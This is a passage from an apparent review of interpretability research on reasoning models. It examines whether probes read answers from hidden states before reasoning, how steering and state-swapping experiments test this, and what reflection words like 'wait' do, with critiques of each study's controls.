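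This may also explain the lower final score on LiveCodeBench, because a filter that withholds reward from high-scoring attempts would disproportionately affect correct ones. Parekh and Goyal trained only one model per condition, so they can't distinguish this effect from variation between training runs.

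## Changing the hidden states directly

Experiments on the text show whether a model's answer depends on the reasoning it wrote. To test whether the answer also depends on the early signal that a probe reads, researchers edit the hidden states while the model runs and check whether the answer changes.

### Why a readable signal may go unused

A probe can rely on information that the model's later layers don't use. Suppose a model judges whether sentences about sport are plausible, and most of the implausible sentences mention two different sports. The hidden state probably contains the number of sports mentioned, and a probe could predict the answer well from that number alone. If the later layers use something else, such as whether the athlete plays the sport, editing the number would change the probe's output but not the model's answer.

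*Committed Before Reasoning* (Jo, July 2026), a small study, shows how much a reading of hidden states leaves open. Jo asked Qwen3-8B one question, whether to walk or drive to a car wash 100 metres away. The right answer is to drive, because the car has to be there, but in 210 runs the model recommended walking 194 times and driving 10 times. Jo then gave hidden states from just before the recommendation in 22 traces to an activation oracle, a language model trained to answer questions about another model's hidden states. The oracle answered "walk" for 15 of the 22, compared with 4 of 23 readings from unrelated prompts.

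It also answered "walk" for five of the six traces in which the model went on to recommend driving. Jo suggests that the model leans towards walking by default and that long reasoning occasionally overrides this. But the oracle may have picked up only the topic, since all 22 traces were about a short trip and the unrelated prompts were about subjects like philosophy and recipes. Its answers also depended on how the question was worded. On tokens where the model was already writing its recommendation to walk, the oracle was right in 2 of 16 traces when asked an open question and in 11 when asked to choose between walking and driving. Jo calls the results preliminary. The study never edits a hidden state, so it can't show whether the signal affects the recommendation.

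Researchers can edit a hidden state $h$ in three ways. In the table, $d$ is a direction of length 1, and the example uses $h = (2, 1)$ and $d = (1, 0)$.

| Edit | Formula | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Add a direction | $h' = h + \alpha d$ | With $\alpha = -3$, the state becomes (−1, 1) |
| Remove a direction | $h' = h - (h \cdot d)\,d$ | The state becomes (0, 1) |
| Replace the whole state | $h' = h_{\text{donor}}$ | With a donor state of (−2, 4), the state becomes (−2, 4) |

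Adding a direction, often called steering, tests whether a stronger signal changes the answer as expected. Removing the direction tests whether the answer depends on it. Replacing the state with one from another run doesn't require guessing which direction matters, but it brings in everything else in that state. Any large edit can damage the model's output for reasons unrelated to the signal, so each test needs a comparison edit of the same size in a direction with no relevant meaning.

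### Steering along the probe's direction

Cox and colleagues ran a large steering experiment on five instruction-tuned models, which are trained to follow requests but not to reason at length. They used Gemma 2 with 2 and 9 billion parameters, and Qwen 2.5 with 1.5, 3 and 7 billion. The models answered four kinds of yes/no question: whether a historical sentence contains an anachronism (such as an iPhone at Iwo Jima), whether an action is socially acceptable, whether a sentence about sport is plausible, and whether a statement follows from clues about the order of some objects.

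Each prompt ended with "Let's think step by step:". To predict whether the model would answer "yes" or "no", the researchers built a difference-of-means probe from the hidden states at that final colon, before the model had written anything. They trained the probe on 500 questions per task and tested it on 500 others. They also randomised which letter stood for "yes", so the probe couldn't succeed by predicting a letter.

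In a separate test of the text, the researchers replaced the reasoning behind 50 correct answers for each model and task with either an ellipsis or a version that GPT-5 had minimally edited to imply the opposite answer. The ranges below cover the five models.

| Task | Average gain in accuracy from reasoning | Probe's AUROC | Answers changed by the ellipsis | Answers changed by the edited reasoning |
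|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anachronisms | 1.2 points | 0.988–1.000 | 2–14% | 52–78% |
| Social acceptability | −0.2 points | 0.993–0.998 | 0–2% | 10–38% |
| Sports | 9.4 points | 0.808–0.961 | 10–52% | 16–54% |
| Logical deduction | 9.7 points | 0.688–0.878 | 0–20% | 18–40% |

Probes predicted the final answer with an AUROC above 0.9 on most tasks, but not on logical deduction, where reasoning helped most. Cox and colleagues infer that the models work out the answer to these problems while writing. The differences between models don't fit that explanation well. On logical deduction, Gemma 2 9B gained 24 points from reasoning and its answers were the easiest to predict (0.878), while Gemma 2 2B gained nothing and its answers were the hardest to predict (0.688). Perhaps the weaker model's answers were less consistent, which would make them harder for any probe to predict.

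For the main test, the researchers added $\alpha w$, a multiple of the probe's direction, to the hidden state of every token after the colon, at the layer where the probe had scored best. A positive $\alpha$ pushes towards "yes" and a negative one towards "no". They took questions the model had answered correctly, pushed towards the wrong answer with strengths from 2 to 20, and counted how often the answer flipped. For comparison, they also pushed with random vectors of the same length as $w$ and at right angles to it.

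Steering with $w$ flipped more answers than steering with random directions. The difference was largest for Gemma 2 9B and Qwen 2.5 7B, which were the least affected by random steering. *Decoding Answers Before Chain-of-Thought*, a conference abstract of the same work by Cox, Kianersi and Garriga-Alonso, reports a flip rate above 50% for $w$. The full paper's abstract no longer gives a figure.

Pushes along random directions flipped up to about half of the answers. A model too damaged to reason would guess, and a guess on a yes/no question flips the answer half the time. A flip rate well above 50% therefore suggests a more specific effect than damage. However, the rates cover only outputs with a recognisable answer, and these became rarer as the pushes grew stronger.

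The experiment also leaves unchanged the hidden state in which the probe found the answer. The push starts after the colon and continues through the whole reasoning text, including the tokens where the model states its answer. The experiment therefore shows that the direction influences the answer when applied throughout the reasoning, but not that the model's own early signal, at its natural strength, determines the answer.

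### Invented premises and conclusions that don't follow

GPT-5-mini sorted the reasoning behind the flipped answers by whether it contained a false premise and whether the answer followed from it. In one pattern, which Cox and colleagues call confabulation, the model invents a fact that supports the new answer. For example, a model steered towards "yes" on a sentence about Lionel Messi shooting a free throw wrote that Messi is a basketball player and judged the sentence plausible. In the other pattern, non-entailment, the premises are true but the answer doesn't follow. One model correctly restated that limes were the cheapest fruit on a stall, then judged the statement "Limes is the cheapest" implausible.

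These two patterns made up less than half of a random sample of 200 flipped answers. GPT-5-mini classified 47 as confabulation and 40 as non-entailment. It found both faults in another 108, where the premises were false and the answer didn't follow from them, and rated the other five as sound. When it classified the same 200 again, 81.5% of the labels stayed the same. The share with both faults rose with the strength of the push, so some of the flips probably come from general damage.

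Cox and colleagues argue that in the non-entailment cases the new answer can't have come from the text, because the text supports the original answer. But the push also acts on the answer tokens, so it could have changed the model's choice there without affecting any earlier belief. They acknowledge this and propose stopping the push before the model reaches its final answer.

Confabulation is better evidence of what the direction represents. A bias towards writing "yes" at the end would not explain why a model invents a fact about Messi several sentences earlier. When the researchers passed the direction through the model's output matrix, the highest-scoring tokens tended to be general concepts, such as "impossible" for the anachronism task. The direction may therefore represent a judgement like "this doesn't fit" that leads to the answer, rather than the answer itself.

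### Steering reasoning models

The same method had almost no effect on GPT-OSS 20B, the one reasoning model Cox and colleagues tested. Before the reasoning, its answers were much harder to read than those of the instruction-tuned models, except on anachronisms, where the AUROC was again above 0.9. Even on those questions, steering flipped barely more answers than random directions did. Cox and colleagues suspect that reasoning models depend more on what they write, because reinforcement learning rewards text that leads to right answers.

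Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026), in *Therefore I am. I Think*, did steer reasoning models, though on a different kind of decision. They gave Qwen3-4B and GLM-Z1-9B a request and a list of tools (programs the model can call), and the model had to choose whether to call a tool or reply without one. A linear probe predicted the choice before the model had written any reasoning, with an AUROC above 0.9 for both models on both benchmarks. Much of the probe's performance could come from the prompt, since some prompts listed no tools.

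The researchers steered the model with the difference between the average hidden states for the two choices, applying it to both the prompt and the model's output. The table shows how often the strongest steering reversed the model's choice, with 100 examples per cell.

| Model and benchmark | Stopped a tool call | Caused a tool call |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, When2Call | 49% | 62% |
| Qwen3-4B, BFCL | 26% | 53% |
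| GLM-Z1-9B, When2Call | 11% | 21% |
| GLM-Z1-9B, BFCL | 58% | 79% |

At the weakest strength, steering changed 3% to 29% of choices. A direction from an unrelated true/false task, computed using examples with similar activation sizes, changed none. The steered traces were usually longer and often included arguments for the new choice. When a user asked for the song "Baby Shark" and the only tool set the volume, Qwen3-4B normally explained that it couldn't play music. After steering, it reasoned that the user might want the volume tool and set the volume to 100.

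The failure with GPT-OSS 20B may have little to do with reasoning. Esakkiraja and colleagues left that model out of their steering tests because they think its mixture-of-experts design, which sends each token through only some of the network's components, calls for a different steering technique. The tasks also differ, since the choice to call a tool may depend on a single feature of the request, unlike the answer to a logic puzzle.

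Qwen3-4B was also easier to steer when it reasoned. The strongest push changed 26% to 62% of its choices with reasoning mode on, and 18% to 29% with it off. If the trace only justified a choice the model had already made, reasoning shouldn't make that choice easier to change. The longer text gives the push more tokens to act on, and each altered sentence can influence the next.

### Removing the answer's direction

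Li and colleagues took the opposite approach and tried to remove the answer from the hidden state. Their direction didn't come from a probe. It was the answer token's own column of the output matrix, scaled to length 1. At one layer, they edited the hidden state of the latest token:

$$h' = h - \alpha\,(h \cdot d)\,d$$

With $\alpha = 1$, this removes the direction exactly. The researchers tried strengths of 1, 3, 5 and 10 and reported whichever changed the answer's probability the most. At strengths above 1 the edit no longer removes the signal but reverses it, because

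$$h' \cdot d = (1-\alpha)\,(h \cdot d)$$

If the hidden state has a component of 2 along the answer's direction, a strength of 10 turns it into −18. This pushes the model away from the answer, which is a different test from removing the signal.

The researchers measured how often editing the hidden states changed an answer from right to wrong or from wrong to right. They tested two Qwen2.5 models, with 7 and 32 billion parameters, and the distilled R1 models of the same sizes, on three benchmarks and at four depths in the network. The highest of the 48 rates was 55%, for the distilled 32B model on ProsQA at 86% of the way through the layers. The 32B models answered only 20 questions per setting, so this was 11 answers, with a 95% interval of roughly 34% to 74%. The average rate was about 13%, and the rate on GPQA never exceeded 10%.

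Some of the changed answers may have been spelling errors. ProsQA uses invented words such as "wumpus", and under the stronger edits the distilled 32B model sometimes just repeated "ump". In one trace its sentences were intact, but it misspelled "wumpus" as "wumpu". An automatic check could mark such an answer wrong even if the edit had not affected the reasoning.

Li and colleagues report no control with a random direction. A fair control would need to move the hidden state as far as the real edit did. Simply removing a random direction would change almost nothing, because in a space of thousands of dimensions it barely overlaps with the hidden state. Without a fair control, it is unclear how much of the 55% is specific to the answer. Even with one, an edit near the last layer mostly tests whether the model can write a word after researchers suppress that word's score, which is little evidence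 of when the model settled on the answer.

### Replacing one state with another

Han and colleagues swapped hidden states to compare the next answer a model mentions with its final answer. They used Qwen3.5-4B on the DecisionDepth puzzles, where a probe had read the next mention very accurately and the final answer hardly at all. In 397 traces, they took the token just before the model named a candidate, B, and replaced its layer-20 state with the state from just before the model named a different candidate, C, elsewhere in the same trace.

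| What replaced the state | Next candidate was C | Next candidate was B |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0% | 99.8% |
| State from just before C | 70.0% | 27.7% |
| State from a random position in the trace | 8.6% | 52.4% |
| State from just before another mention of B | 0.6% | 98.2% |
| Random noise of matching size | 0.3% | 99.0% |

The fourth row covers only the 162 traces that mentioned B twice. The controls show that the swap carried over the candidate's identity, since neither noise nor a second state for B had much effect. But the final answer changed in only 0.5% of the swapped traces (about two), compared with 0.3% without a swap.

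As Han and colleagues point out, the first result is nearly inevitable, because the model writes the name from that state. The second result is not very surprising either, because the probe had found little sign of the final answer at these tokens, so the swap probably carried over little information about it. The model also still had the whole puzzle to reason from, and it normally solves 98.7% of these puzzles. The swap shows that a candidate can be readable from the hidden states, and can control the next words, without determining the model's conclusion. The researchers call the experiment exploratory and did not set a limit in advance for how small a change would count as no effect.

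Their earlier attempt at steering changed none of 400 answers, even at the point where the model writes its answer. Steering can therefore fail because the method is too weak. This may also explain why Jia and Mu could not steer models that had received a corrupted step.

### Copying reasoning states into a direct answer

Mehrafarin, Parekh and Konstas (2026), in *When Chain-of-Thought Fails, the Solution Hides in the Hidden States*, tested whether the hidden states of a reasoning text contain enough information to solve the problem without the text. They ran instruction-tuned Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B twice on each GSM8K question, first letting the model reason step by step and then requiring a direct answer. They took the hidden state of one token from the first run, used it to replace the last prompt token's state at the same layer in the second run, and let the model continue. They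 repeated this for every token and every other layer.

Without copying, Llama's direct runs got 8.7% of questions right and Qwen's got 19.8%. With copying, at least one state led to the right answer on over 99% of questions, including most of those where the original reasoning had gone wrong. The 99% figure depends on many attempts per question, since a typical Llama text of 179 tokens gives nearly 3,000 combinations of token and layer. When the researchers replaced the states that had worked with random vectors of the same length, 20.7% of the vectors still led to the right answer, so disturbing the direct run is sometimes enough.

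If the copied states carried an answer that the model had been building up, states from late in the reasoning should work best. The researchers found the reverse:

| Where the copied token came from | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| First quarter of the text | 33.6% | 36.0% |
| Last quarter of the text | 22.0% | 23.2% |
| Verbs | 41.8% | 47.4% |
| Results of calculations | 19.2% | 11.9% |

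States from verbs often made the model write out its reasoning despite the instruction to answer directly, and it then solved the problem in the new text. States from mathematical tokens more often made it give a short answer, which was rarely right. In many of the successes, the hidden state probably restarted the reasoning rather than supplying a finished answer.

Two of the same researchers went further in *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (November 2026), which covers 25 tasks. Copied states had success rates of 17% for Llama and 28% for Qwen, well below the 46% and 52% of direct runs without copying. A typical copied state therefore seems to have made the answer worse.

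For each question, the researchers then separated the states that had worked from those that had not. They averaged each group and subtracted half the average of the states that had not worked from the average of those that had. They then rotated the last prompt state to point in the resulting direction, keeping its length the same.

| Method | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Direct answer | 46% | 52% |
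| Step-by-step reasoning | 69% | 77% |
| Direct answer, rotated along the question's own direction | 85% | 86% |
| Direct answer, rotated towards the average failed state | 9% | 16% |
| Direct answer, rotated along the average direction for the task | 46% | 50% |

The rotated runs used 19 tokens per question on average, about a tenth of what step-by-step reasoning used. But the researchers needed the correct answer to sort the states, so the direction contains information about that answer. On a yes/no question, for example, the states that work are those that lead the model to the correct option, and their average should do the same. When the researchers averaged the directions over a whole task, the advantage disappeared. A model trained to predict the direction from the prompt alone didn't help either.

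These experiments show that a single hidden state can control a direct answer, making it better or worse. They don't show that the model had settled on the right answer before or during its reasoning. The November study leaves open whether models trained to reason at length would behave the same way.

### Whether the early answer causes the final one

Suppose an early hidden state favours option B and the model later answers B. The state could have led to that answer in two ways. The model might use the state directly when it answers, in which case the reasoning in between adds nothing. Or the state might shape the reasoning and the model might take its answer from there, in which case the text matters even though a probe could predict the answer in advance. Steering applied throughout the trace can act in both ways at once, so a flipped answer doesn't distinguish between them.

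The non-entailment cases in Cox and colleagues' experiments are the best evidence for the direct route, though the push on the answer tokens weakens that evidence. The evidence for the route through the text is at least as strong. In the anachronism task, answers could be read almost perfectly from the hidden states before the reasoning began, yet slightly edited reasoning that pointed the other way reversed 52% to 78% of them. This happened even though the models could usually give the same answers without reasoning. So an early answer can influence the final one without determining it.

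It is unknown how far these results carry over to the large reasoning models. The largest model in these experiments has 32 billion parameters, and the study that edited its hidden states had the weakest controls. None of the experiments changed the hidden states of DeepSeek-R1, whose answers on MMLU are the clearest case of early readability.

A cleaner test would edit only the last state before the reasoning, with a random edit of the same size for comparison, and then let the model reason without further edits. If the answer flipped, the researchers could give the reasoning text to an unedited copy of the model and force an answer. If the copy also gave the new answer, the text would be enough to produce the change. If it gave the original answer, the change must have passed through the hidden states.

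## What happens at "wait" and other words of reconsideration

Readers would most expect the answer in a trace to change at words such as "wait", "hmm" and "alternatively". Researchers can count how often it does, but when the answer stays the same, they have a harder time telling whether the model needs the passages around these words.

### How often the answer changes

Cheng, Sodagar and colleagues (2026), in *On the Interplay Between Backtracking and Latent Confidence Directions in Reasoning Models*, counted answer proposals in traces from three 32-billion-parameter models. An answer proposal is a sentence that states a candidate answer at which the model could stop. "So the answer is 12" is a proposal, but "maybe it's 12" and "let me make sure that 12 is right" are not. A language model identified the proposals, and about nine in ten of those it identified matched the researchers' own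 labels. The questions came from GPQA-Diamond, MMLU-Pro and three sets of math problems (AIME 2026, GSM8K and OMEGA-500).

| Model | Traces with one answer throughout | Average proposals in those traces | Traces with two or more answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | 84.4% | 8.6 | 15.6% |
| Qwen3-32B | 89.3% | 6.0 | 10.7% |
| Distilled Qwen 32B | 87.6% | 4.7 | 12.4% |

In 84% to 89% of traces, the model proposed only one distinct answer, and it did so five to nine times. In all three models, a reflection word immediately followed more than half of the proposals before the last one. After the last proposal, this happened less than 2% of the time.

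The count probably makes the answers look a little steadier than they are. It leaves out hedged guesses, so a trace that leans towards 12 for a page and then settles on 15 is counted as having one answer. Cheng and colleagues also excluded traces that reached the token limit without an answer. The average also combines question sets with very different results. Olmo proposed at least two answers in 21% of its GPQA traces but only 5% of its AIME traces.

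Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, measured how much the repetition improves accuracy. They collected 3,427 traces from each of eight reasoning models on five sets of mathematics problems, and compared the accuracy of the first candidate answer with that of the final one. The text after the first candidate made up 16.8% to 47.8% of the tokens, depending on the model, and raised accuracy by 1.4 to 3.5 percentage points. Over 90% of later candidates repeated the previous answer, and in most models fewer than 2% corrected a wrong one.

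They found more repetition on the easier problem sets and concluded that models don't match their checking to the difficulty of the task. Counts by Cheng and colleagues only partly support this. Among traces with a single answer, the distilled Qwen model made more proposals on GSM8K school problems than on AIME (6.2 versus 4.7), but Olmo and Qwen3 made slightly fewer on GSM8K.

### Why a check that usually confirms can still help

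These figures don't establish that most of the checking is useless. In an invented example, a model answers 1,000 questions, gets 920 right on the first attempt, and then checks every answer.

| First answer | Right after the check | Wrong after the check |
|---|---|---|
| Right (920) | 915 | 5 |
| Wrong (80) | 30 | 50 |

The check fixes 30 errors and spoils 5 right answers, so accuracy rises from 92.0% to 94.5% even though 96.5% of answers never change. If each trace repeats its answer three times after first proposing it, only 1% of the 3,000 repetitions correct an error, which is about the rate Kang and colleagues measured. Unless the 80 wrong answers can be identified in advance, the model has to check all 1,000 to get the 30 corrections.

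The general rule is short. Let $q$ be the chance that the current answer is right, $r$ the share of wrong answers that a check corrects, and $s$ the share of right answers that it spoils. The expected gain in accuracy is

$$\text{gain} = (1-q)\,r - q\,s$$

Here $r$ is 30/80, or 0.375, and $s$ is 5/920, or about 0.005, which gives the gain of 0.025. The gain is positive when $q$ is below $r/(r+s)$, which is 98.6% here. If the model were 99% likely to be right, the same check would do slightly more harm than good. An ideal probe's estimate would barely change during most of these checks.

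Real models lose some accuracy when they skip the checks. Kang and colleagues trained a small language model to detect candidate answers and used it to stop Qwen3-8B at the first one. This saved 29.9% of the tokens and lowered average accuracy from 84.7% to 80.9%. On MATH-500, accuracy fell from 97.4% to 94.4%, which more than doubled the number of wrong answers. Some of the loss may have come from the detector stopping the model at sentences that were not really candidates. They then added a second small model that used only the question to decide whether to let the trace run to a third candidate. This reduced the accuracy loss to 2.9 points and the token saving to 24.5%.

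Cheng and colleagues have data on the two rates in the formula, though only for questions on which a model's answers varied. They took wrong proposals on questions that the model had got right in some trace, and let it continue four times from each. Depending on the model, 16% to 17% of the continuations ended with the right answer. From right proposals on questions that the model had sometimes got wrong, 7% to 12% ended with a wrong answer. At these rates, continuing raises accuracy only while the current answer has less than about a 57% to 69% chance of being right. The estimate is rough because it rests on 40 to 68 proposals per group, but it suggests that on questions like these, later text changes right answers to wrong ones often enough to cancel much of the gain from correcting wrong ones.

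Training seems to improve a model's first answer more than its later checks. Kang and colleagues fine-tuned two ordinary chat models on reasoning traces cut off after one to six candidate answers, with 28 million tokens in each training set. Models trained on traces with six candidates were 4.05 points more accurate than models trained on traces with one. Better first answers accounted for 3.75 of those points and later corrections for 0.3. Training on traces with successful corrections worked no better than training on traces that only confirmed earlier answers. Whatever the mix of the two, the next candidate after a wrong one was right only 4% to 6% of the time. Kang and colleagues also compared two reasoning models before and after reinforcement learning. The accuracy of first answers had risen by 4.6 and 7.7 points, and the later text had added at most 0.3.

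### Taking the words away

Wang, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Wait, We Don't Need to "Wait"!*, tested these words by banning them. They listed common reflection words from QwQ-32B's traces, including "wait", "hmm", "but", "check" and "verify", and added every token in the model's vocabulary that contained one of them. During generation they lowered those tokens' scores so far that the model practically never chose them. The arrows show accuracy before and after the ban, in percent.

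| Model | AMC 2023 | AIME 2024 | AIME 2025 | Tokens saved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QwQ-32B | 91.3 → 95.5 | 73.3 → 71.3 | 66.7 → 68.0 | 16–31% |
| Phi-4-reasoning-plus | 90.0 → 96.0 | 70.0 → 69.3 | 59.3 → 62.7 | 23–29% |
| Qwen3-32B | 97.5 → 96.7 | 81.3 → 83.3 | 66.7 → 64.4 | 13–16% |

Accuracy on these mathematics contests stayed about the same, and the traces became shorter. Some of the gains may be unrelated to reflection, because Wang and colleagues counted any trace that reached 32,768 tokens as wrong, so a ban that helps the model finish in time raises the score by itself. The ban reduced accuracy more outside mathematics. Accuracy fell slightly on GPQA, and on EMMA-mini, a set of questions about images, the model Kimi-VL fell from 34.8% to 27.5% while its traces shrank by 60%.

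A model can still check its work when it is banned from writing these words. In Wang and colleagues' example from Qwen3-32B, the shorter trace produced under the ban still contained two clear checks, one of which ruled out a false solution to an equation. They suggest that the ban makes the model check less readily, and that the passages the model leaves out are mostly redundant.

*Oops, Wait* (Hwang, Heo and colleagues, 2026) got a less favourable result. It first compared the words each model tends to write after a blank line in traces that ended right and traces that ended wrong. In the distilled Qwen 32B, the average probability of "wait" at these points was 15.4% in right traces and 25.8% in wrong ones. "Therefore" was more likely in right traces (4.1%) than in wrong ones (1.6%). Question difficulty could explain much of this, since the comparison pools all questions.

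Hwang and colleagues then suppressed five words typical of wrong traces. Average accuracy over AIME 2024, GPQA and MATH fell from 81.0% to 77.3% for the distilled Qwen, and from 74.7% to 70.1% for QwQ-32B. Suppressing five words typical of right traces lowered it by only 0.8 and 1.5 points, respectively. Wang and colleagues banned far more words in QwQ-32B and saw little harm, but the two results don't necessarily conflict. The words Hwang and colleagues suppressed in QwQ were "this", "if", "in", "the" and "alternatively", and only the last is a reflection word. A model that can't begin a paragraph with "if" or "the" may do worse for reasons unrelated to reconsideration. The drop for the distilled Qwen is better evidence that reflection words matter, because its list included "wait" and "but".

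### What a probe shows at these words

If a model wrote "wait" purely out of habit, the word should be as common when a probe is certain of the answer as when it is not. Boppana and colleagues tested this on R1's MMLU traces. They instructed a text monitor to mark only real changes of course, which it labelled as reconsiderations ("hmm", "but wait"), realisations ("I see now") or backtracks, in which the model corrects itself outright. They then set apart the 215 of 522 traces in which the probe gave the final answer a probability of at least 90% throughout. The table shows the number of marked steps per reasoning step for both R1 and GPT-OSS.

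| Kind of step | R1, confident throughout | R1, other traces | GPT-OSS, confident throughout | GPT-OSS, other traces |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reconsideration | 0.015 | 0.033 | 0.043 | 0.068 |
| Realisation | 0.004 | 0.009 | 0.002 | 0.012 |
| Backtrack | 0.001 | 0.003 | 0.007 | 0.016 |
| All three | 0.020 | 0.045 | 0.053 | 0.096 |

For R1, reconsiderations were about twice as common in the less confident traces. A less confident trace of 40 steps would contain 1.3 on average, compared with 0.6 in a confident trace of the same length. Boppana and colleagues conclude that these steps reflect real uncertainty inside the model.

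The table doesn't support the abstract's stronger claim that such steps occur "almost exclusively" in responses where the probe shows large shifts. R1's overall rate of 0.038 implies that the confident traces, in which the probe stayed confident throughout, contained about 28% of all steps and about 15% of the marked ones. The other group can also include traces without a large shift, such as one in which the probe's confidence climbs steadily from 85% to 99%.

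The split also favours the conclusion because a reconsideration that lowers the probe's confidence below 90%, even briefly, removes the trace from the confident group, so that group no longer includes the reconsideration. Longer traces also have more chances to fall below 90%. Harder questions probably cause both lower confidence and more reconsideration, so the difference between groups doesn't show that any particular "wait" coincides with a change inside the model.

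Boppana and colleagues tested separately whether reconsiderations coincide with shifts in the probe's prediction. They defined a shift as a change of at least 20 points in the leading answer's probability from one step to the next, and asked whether a reconsideration was more likely in the ten steps after a shift. For R1 on MMLU, reconsiderations were about twice as likely after a shift as in stretches without one. This did not hold on GPQA, and shifts were hardly more common after a reconsideration than elsewhere. For GPT-OSS on MMLU, 59% of the windows after a shift contained a reconsideration, compared with 35% of the others, but on GPQA reconsiderations were less common after a shift. There was also some sign that in GPT-OSS the reconsideration came before the shift. The results changed a good deal with the window size and the threshold, and the researchers found no consistent order.

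Individual traces can still show a clear change. In R1's trace on the Python 3 question, the text and the probe's prediction changed together, so a reader would have seen the change when it happened, unlike in the "New World Order" trace. But the attention probe's input also includes the sentence in which the model names the difference between the Python versions, so its prediction would change at that step whether the text followed an internal change or caused one.

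### "Wait" before and after the jump

Hwang and colleagues sorted the word by its position instead. They forced answers at many points in each trace and recorded the probability $P_t$ that the model gave to the correct one. They then found the point where the average of the next four readings exceeds the average of the previous four by the most:

$$t^* = \arg\max_t \left[\frac{1}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{4} P_{t+i} - \frac{1}{4}\sum_{i=1}^{4} P_{t-i}\right]$$

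In traces that reached the right answer, this was usually a sudden jump, much like the commitment boundary that Scalena and colleagues measured. Hwang and colleagues call a "wait" before the jump a rethink (typically something like "wait, but in this case") and a "wait" after it a recall (typically something like "wait, but let me double-check").

The distilled Qwen 32B learned from about 800,000 examples, while s1.1-32B started from the same Qwen model and learned from only about 1,000 of R1's traces. The two wrote similar numbers of recalls, but s1.1 wrote about 1.5 times as many rethinks. After a rethink, the probability of the correct answer was about four times as likely to rise by more than 80 points within 384 tokens in the distilled Qwen as in s1.1. So a small set of examples seems to have taught s1.1 to write "wait" without teaching it to make good use of the passage that follows.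 Consistent with this, suppressing words caused no such loss of accuracy for s1.1, which gained 1.0 point without the words typical of wrong traces and 4.7 points without those typical of right ones.

The labels depend on knowing how the trace ended, which limits what they can show about "wait" itself. Every rethink comes before the largest rise in the trace, so some rise must eventually follow it. A fair test would compare the 384 tokens after "wait" with the 384 tokens after other sentence openings. The recalls have the reverse problem. If a trace ends with the right answer, a "wait" after the jump can't have permanently overturned that answer, and traces in which a late second thought ruined a right answer are counted among the wrong ones. Hwang and colleagues call their analysis correlational and say that establishing what the word does would require intervening on individual uses of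 it.

### Hidden states just before "wait"

A hidden state just before "wait" is bound to carry some sign of the word itself, so a difference would be informative only if it reflected something more.

Zhu, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *From Emergence to Control*, controlled for the current token. They compared the hidden states of tokens right before "wait", which are mostly full stops and closing brackets, with those of the same kinds of token where no reflection followed within 100 tokens. In a two-dimensional projection of a middle layer, the two groups separated both in the 1.5-billion-parameter distilled Qwen and in Qwen2.5-1.5B, the model it was made from, which had no training on reasoning traces. Qwen2.5-1.5B reflected in only 0.6% of its own answers to MATH-500. When the researchers gave it the distilled model's reasoning up to the point where the distilled model had written "wait",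 it reflected in 18.6% of cases.

The researchers built a steering direction from the difference between the two group averages. Steering the model along this direction raised accuracy by up to 12% on the benchmarks, and steering against it shortened the output by over 32% without a significant loss of accuracy. A model of this size gets many questions wrong at first, so it has more to gain from further attempts than the larger models in the other experiments.

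Troitskii, Pal and colleagues (2025), in *Internal states before wait modulate reasoning patterns*, took the states apart in more detail. They trained a crosscoder, a tool that rewrites the hidden states of two related models as combinations of a shared set of directions, called features. The models were the distilled Llama 8B and its base model, and the crosscoder had 32,768 features. For each feature $j$ they estimated how much it contributes to the probability of "wait" in the position just before the word:

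$$m_j = P(\text{wait}) - P(\text{wait} \mid \text{feature } j \text{ set to } 0)$$

The 50 features that raise the probability most tend to be active on "wait" and "but" themselves. The 50 that lower it most are more varied, and some are active where the model is finishing its reasoning or starting it again.

The researchers then pushed the model along each feature on one example, a search for three primes that add up to 100. With some of the features that lower the probability of "wait", the model went back to its first approach, kept repeating that it didn't know, or brought up unrelated facts. Strong pushes along features that raise the probability often produced strings of "wait wait wait". On 100 MATH-500 problems, the model's normal accuracy was 81%. Pushing along three features that lower the probability left accuracy between 79% and 84%, while pushing along one that raises it cut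 accuracy to 61%. All four made the typical answer 21% to 45% longer. The push was one and a half times as long as the hidden state, so general damage could explain both the lost accuracy and the longer answers. Pushing the model towards "wait" evidently doesn't produce useful reconsideration by itself.

### Steering a model's confidence

A direction built from the hidden states before "wait" may represent little more than the word itself. Two studies avoided this problem by looking for confidence elsewhere and then testing whether it affects backtracking.

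*The Value Axis* (Jiang, Kauvar and Lindsey, 2026) builds its direction from 300 invented conversations in which a model has to guess a hidden rule for rewriting a paragraph, such as "include a dash". A user marks each attempt +1 or −1. Once the model in the conversation has found the rule, its next paragraph satisfies the rule partway through. The direction is the average of Qwen3-8B's hidden states over the part after that point minus the average over the part before. It separated the two parts with an AUROC above 0.95 on rules not used to build it.

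They then applied the direction to ten traces for each of 455 AIME questions. Traces that contained a phrase like "wait" or "actually" scored lower along the direction than traces of similar length that did not, and the score dropped sharply right before the phrase. Pushing the model towards high scores made it backtrack less, and pushing it towards low scores made it backtrack more. The direction comes from a game about paragraphs, so it is unlikely to be a detector for the word "wait". It isn't specific to reconsideration, since the same push also made the model write shorter programs with fewer comments.

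Cheng and colleagues derived their direction from the model's stated confidence. After each answer proposal, they added an unfinished sentence for the model to complete with a confidence rating from 0 to 9, then averaged the digits, weighted by the probability the model gave each one. If 9 gets 50%, 8 gets 30% and 7 gets 20%, the rating is 8.3. The rating alone only weakly predicted whether the model would stop at that proposal, with a rank correlation of 0.15 when a perfect rating could have reached about 0.59. In traces that ended in a wrong answer, the correlation was 0.01.

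They then split the proposals at the median rating, took 100 from each half, and built a difference-of-means direction that points from low ratings to high ones. For comparison, they built a commitment direction from the difference between final proposals and earlier ones. They pushed the hidden state of a proposal's last token along each direction and measured the change in the probability that the next word is a reflection word, and tested whether the rating changed too. Each cell gives the effect of pushing against the direction, then along it.

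| Model | Direction | Probability of a reflection word | Rating from 0 to 9 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 32B | Confidence | +0.36 / −0.22 | −3.5 / +1.2 |
| Olmo 3 32B | Commitment | +0.26 / −0.30 | −0.5 / +0.6 |
| Qwen3-32B | Confidence | +0.42 / −0.22 | −3.3 / +1.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | Commitment | +0.40 / −0.24 | −0.6 / +0.6 |
| Distilled Qwen 32B | Confidence | +0.40 / −0.34 | −5.2 / +0.9 |
| Distilled Qwen 32B | Commitment | +0.43 / −0.38 | −0.3 / +0.3 |

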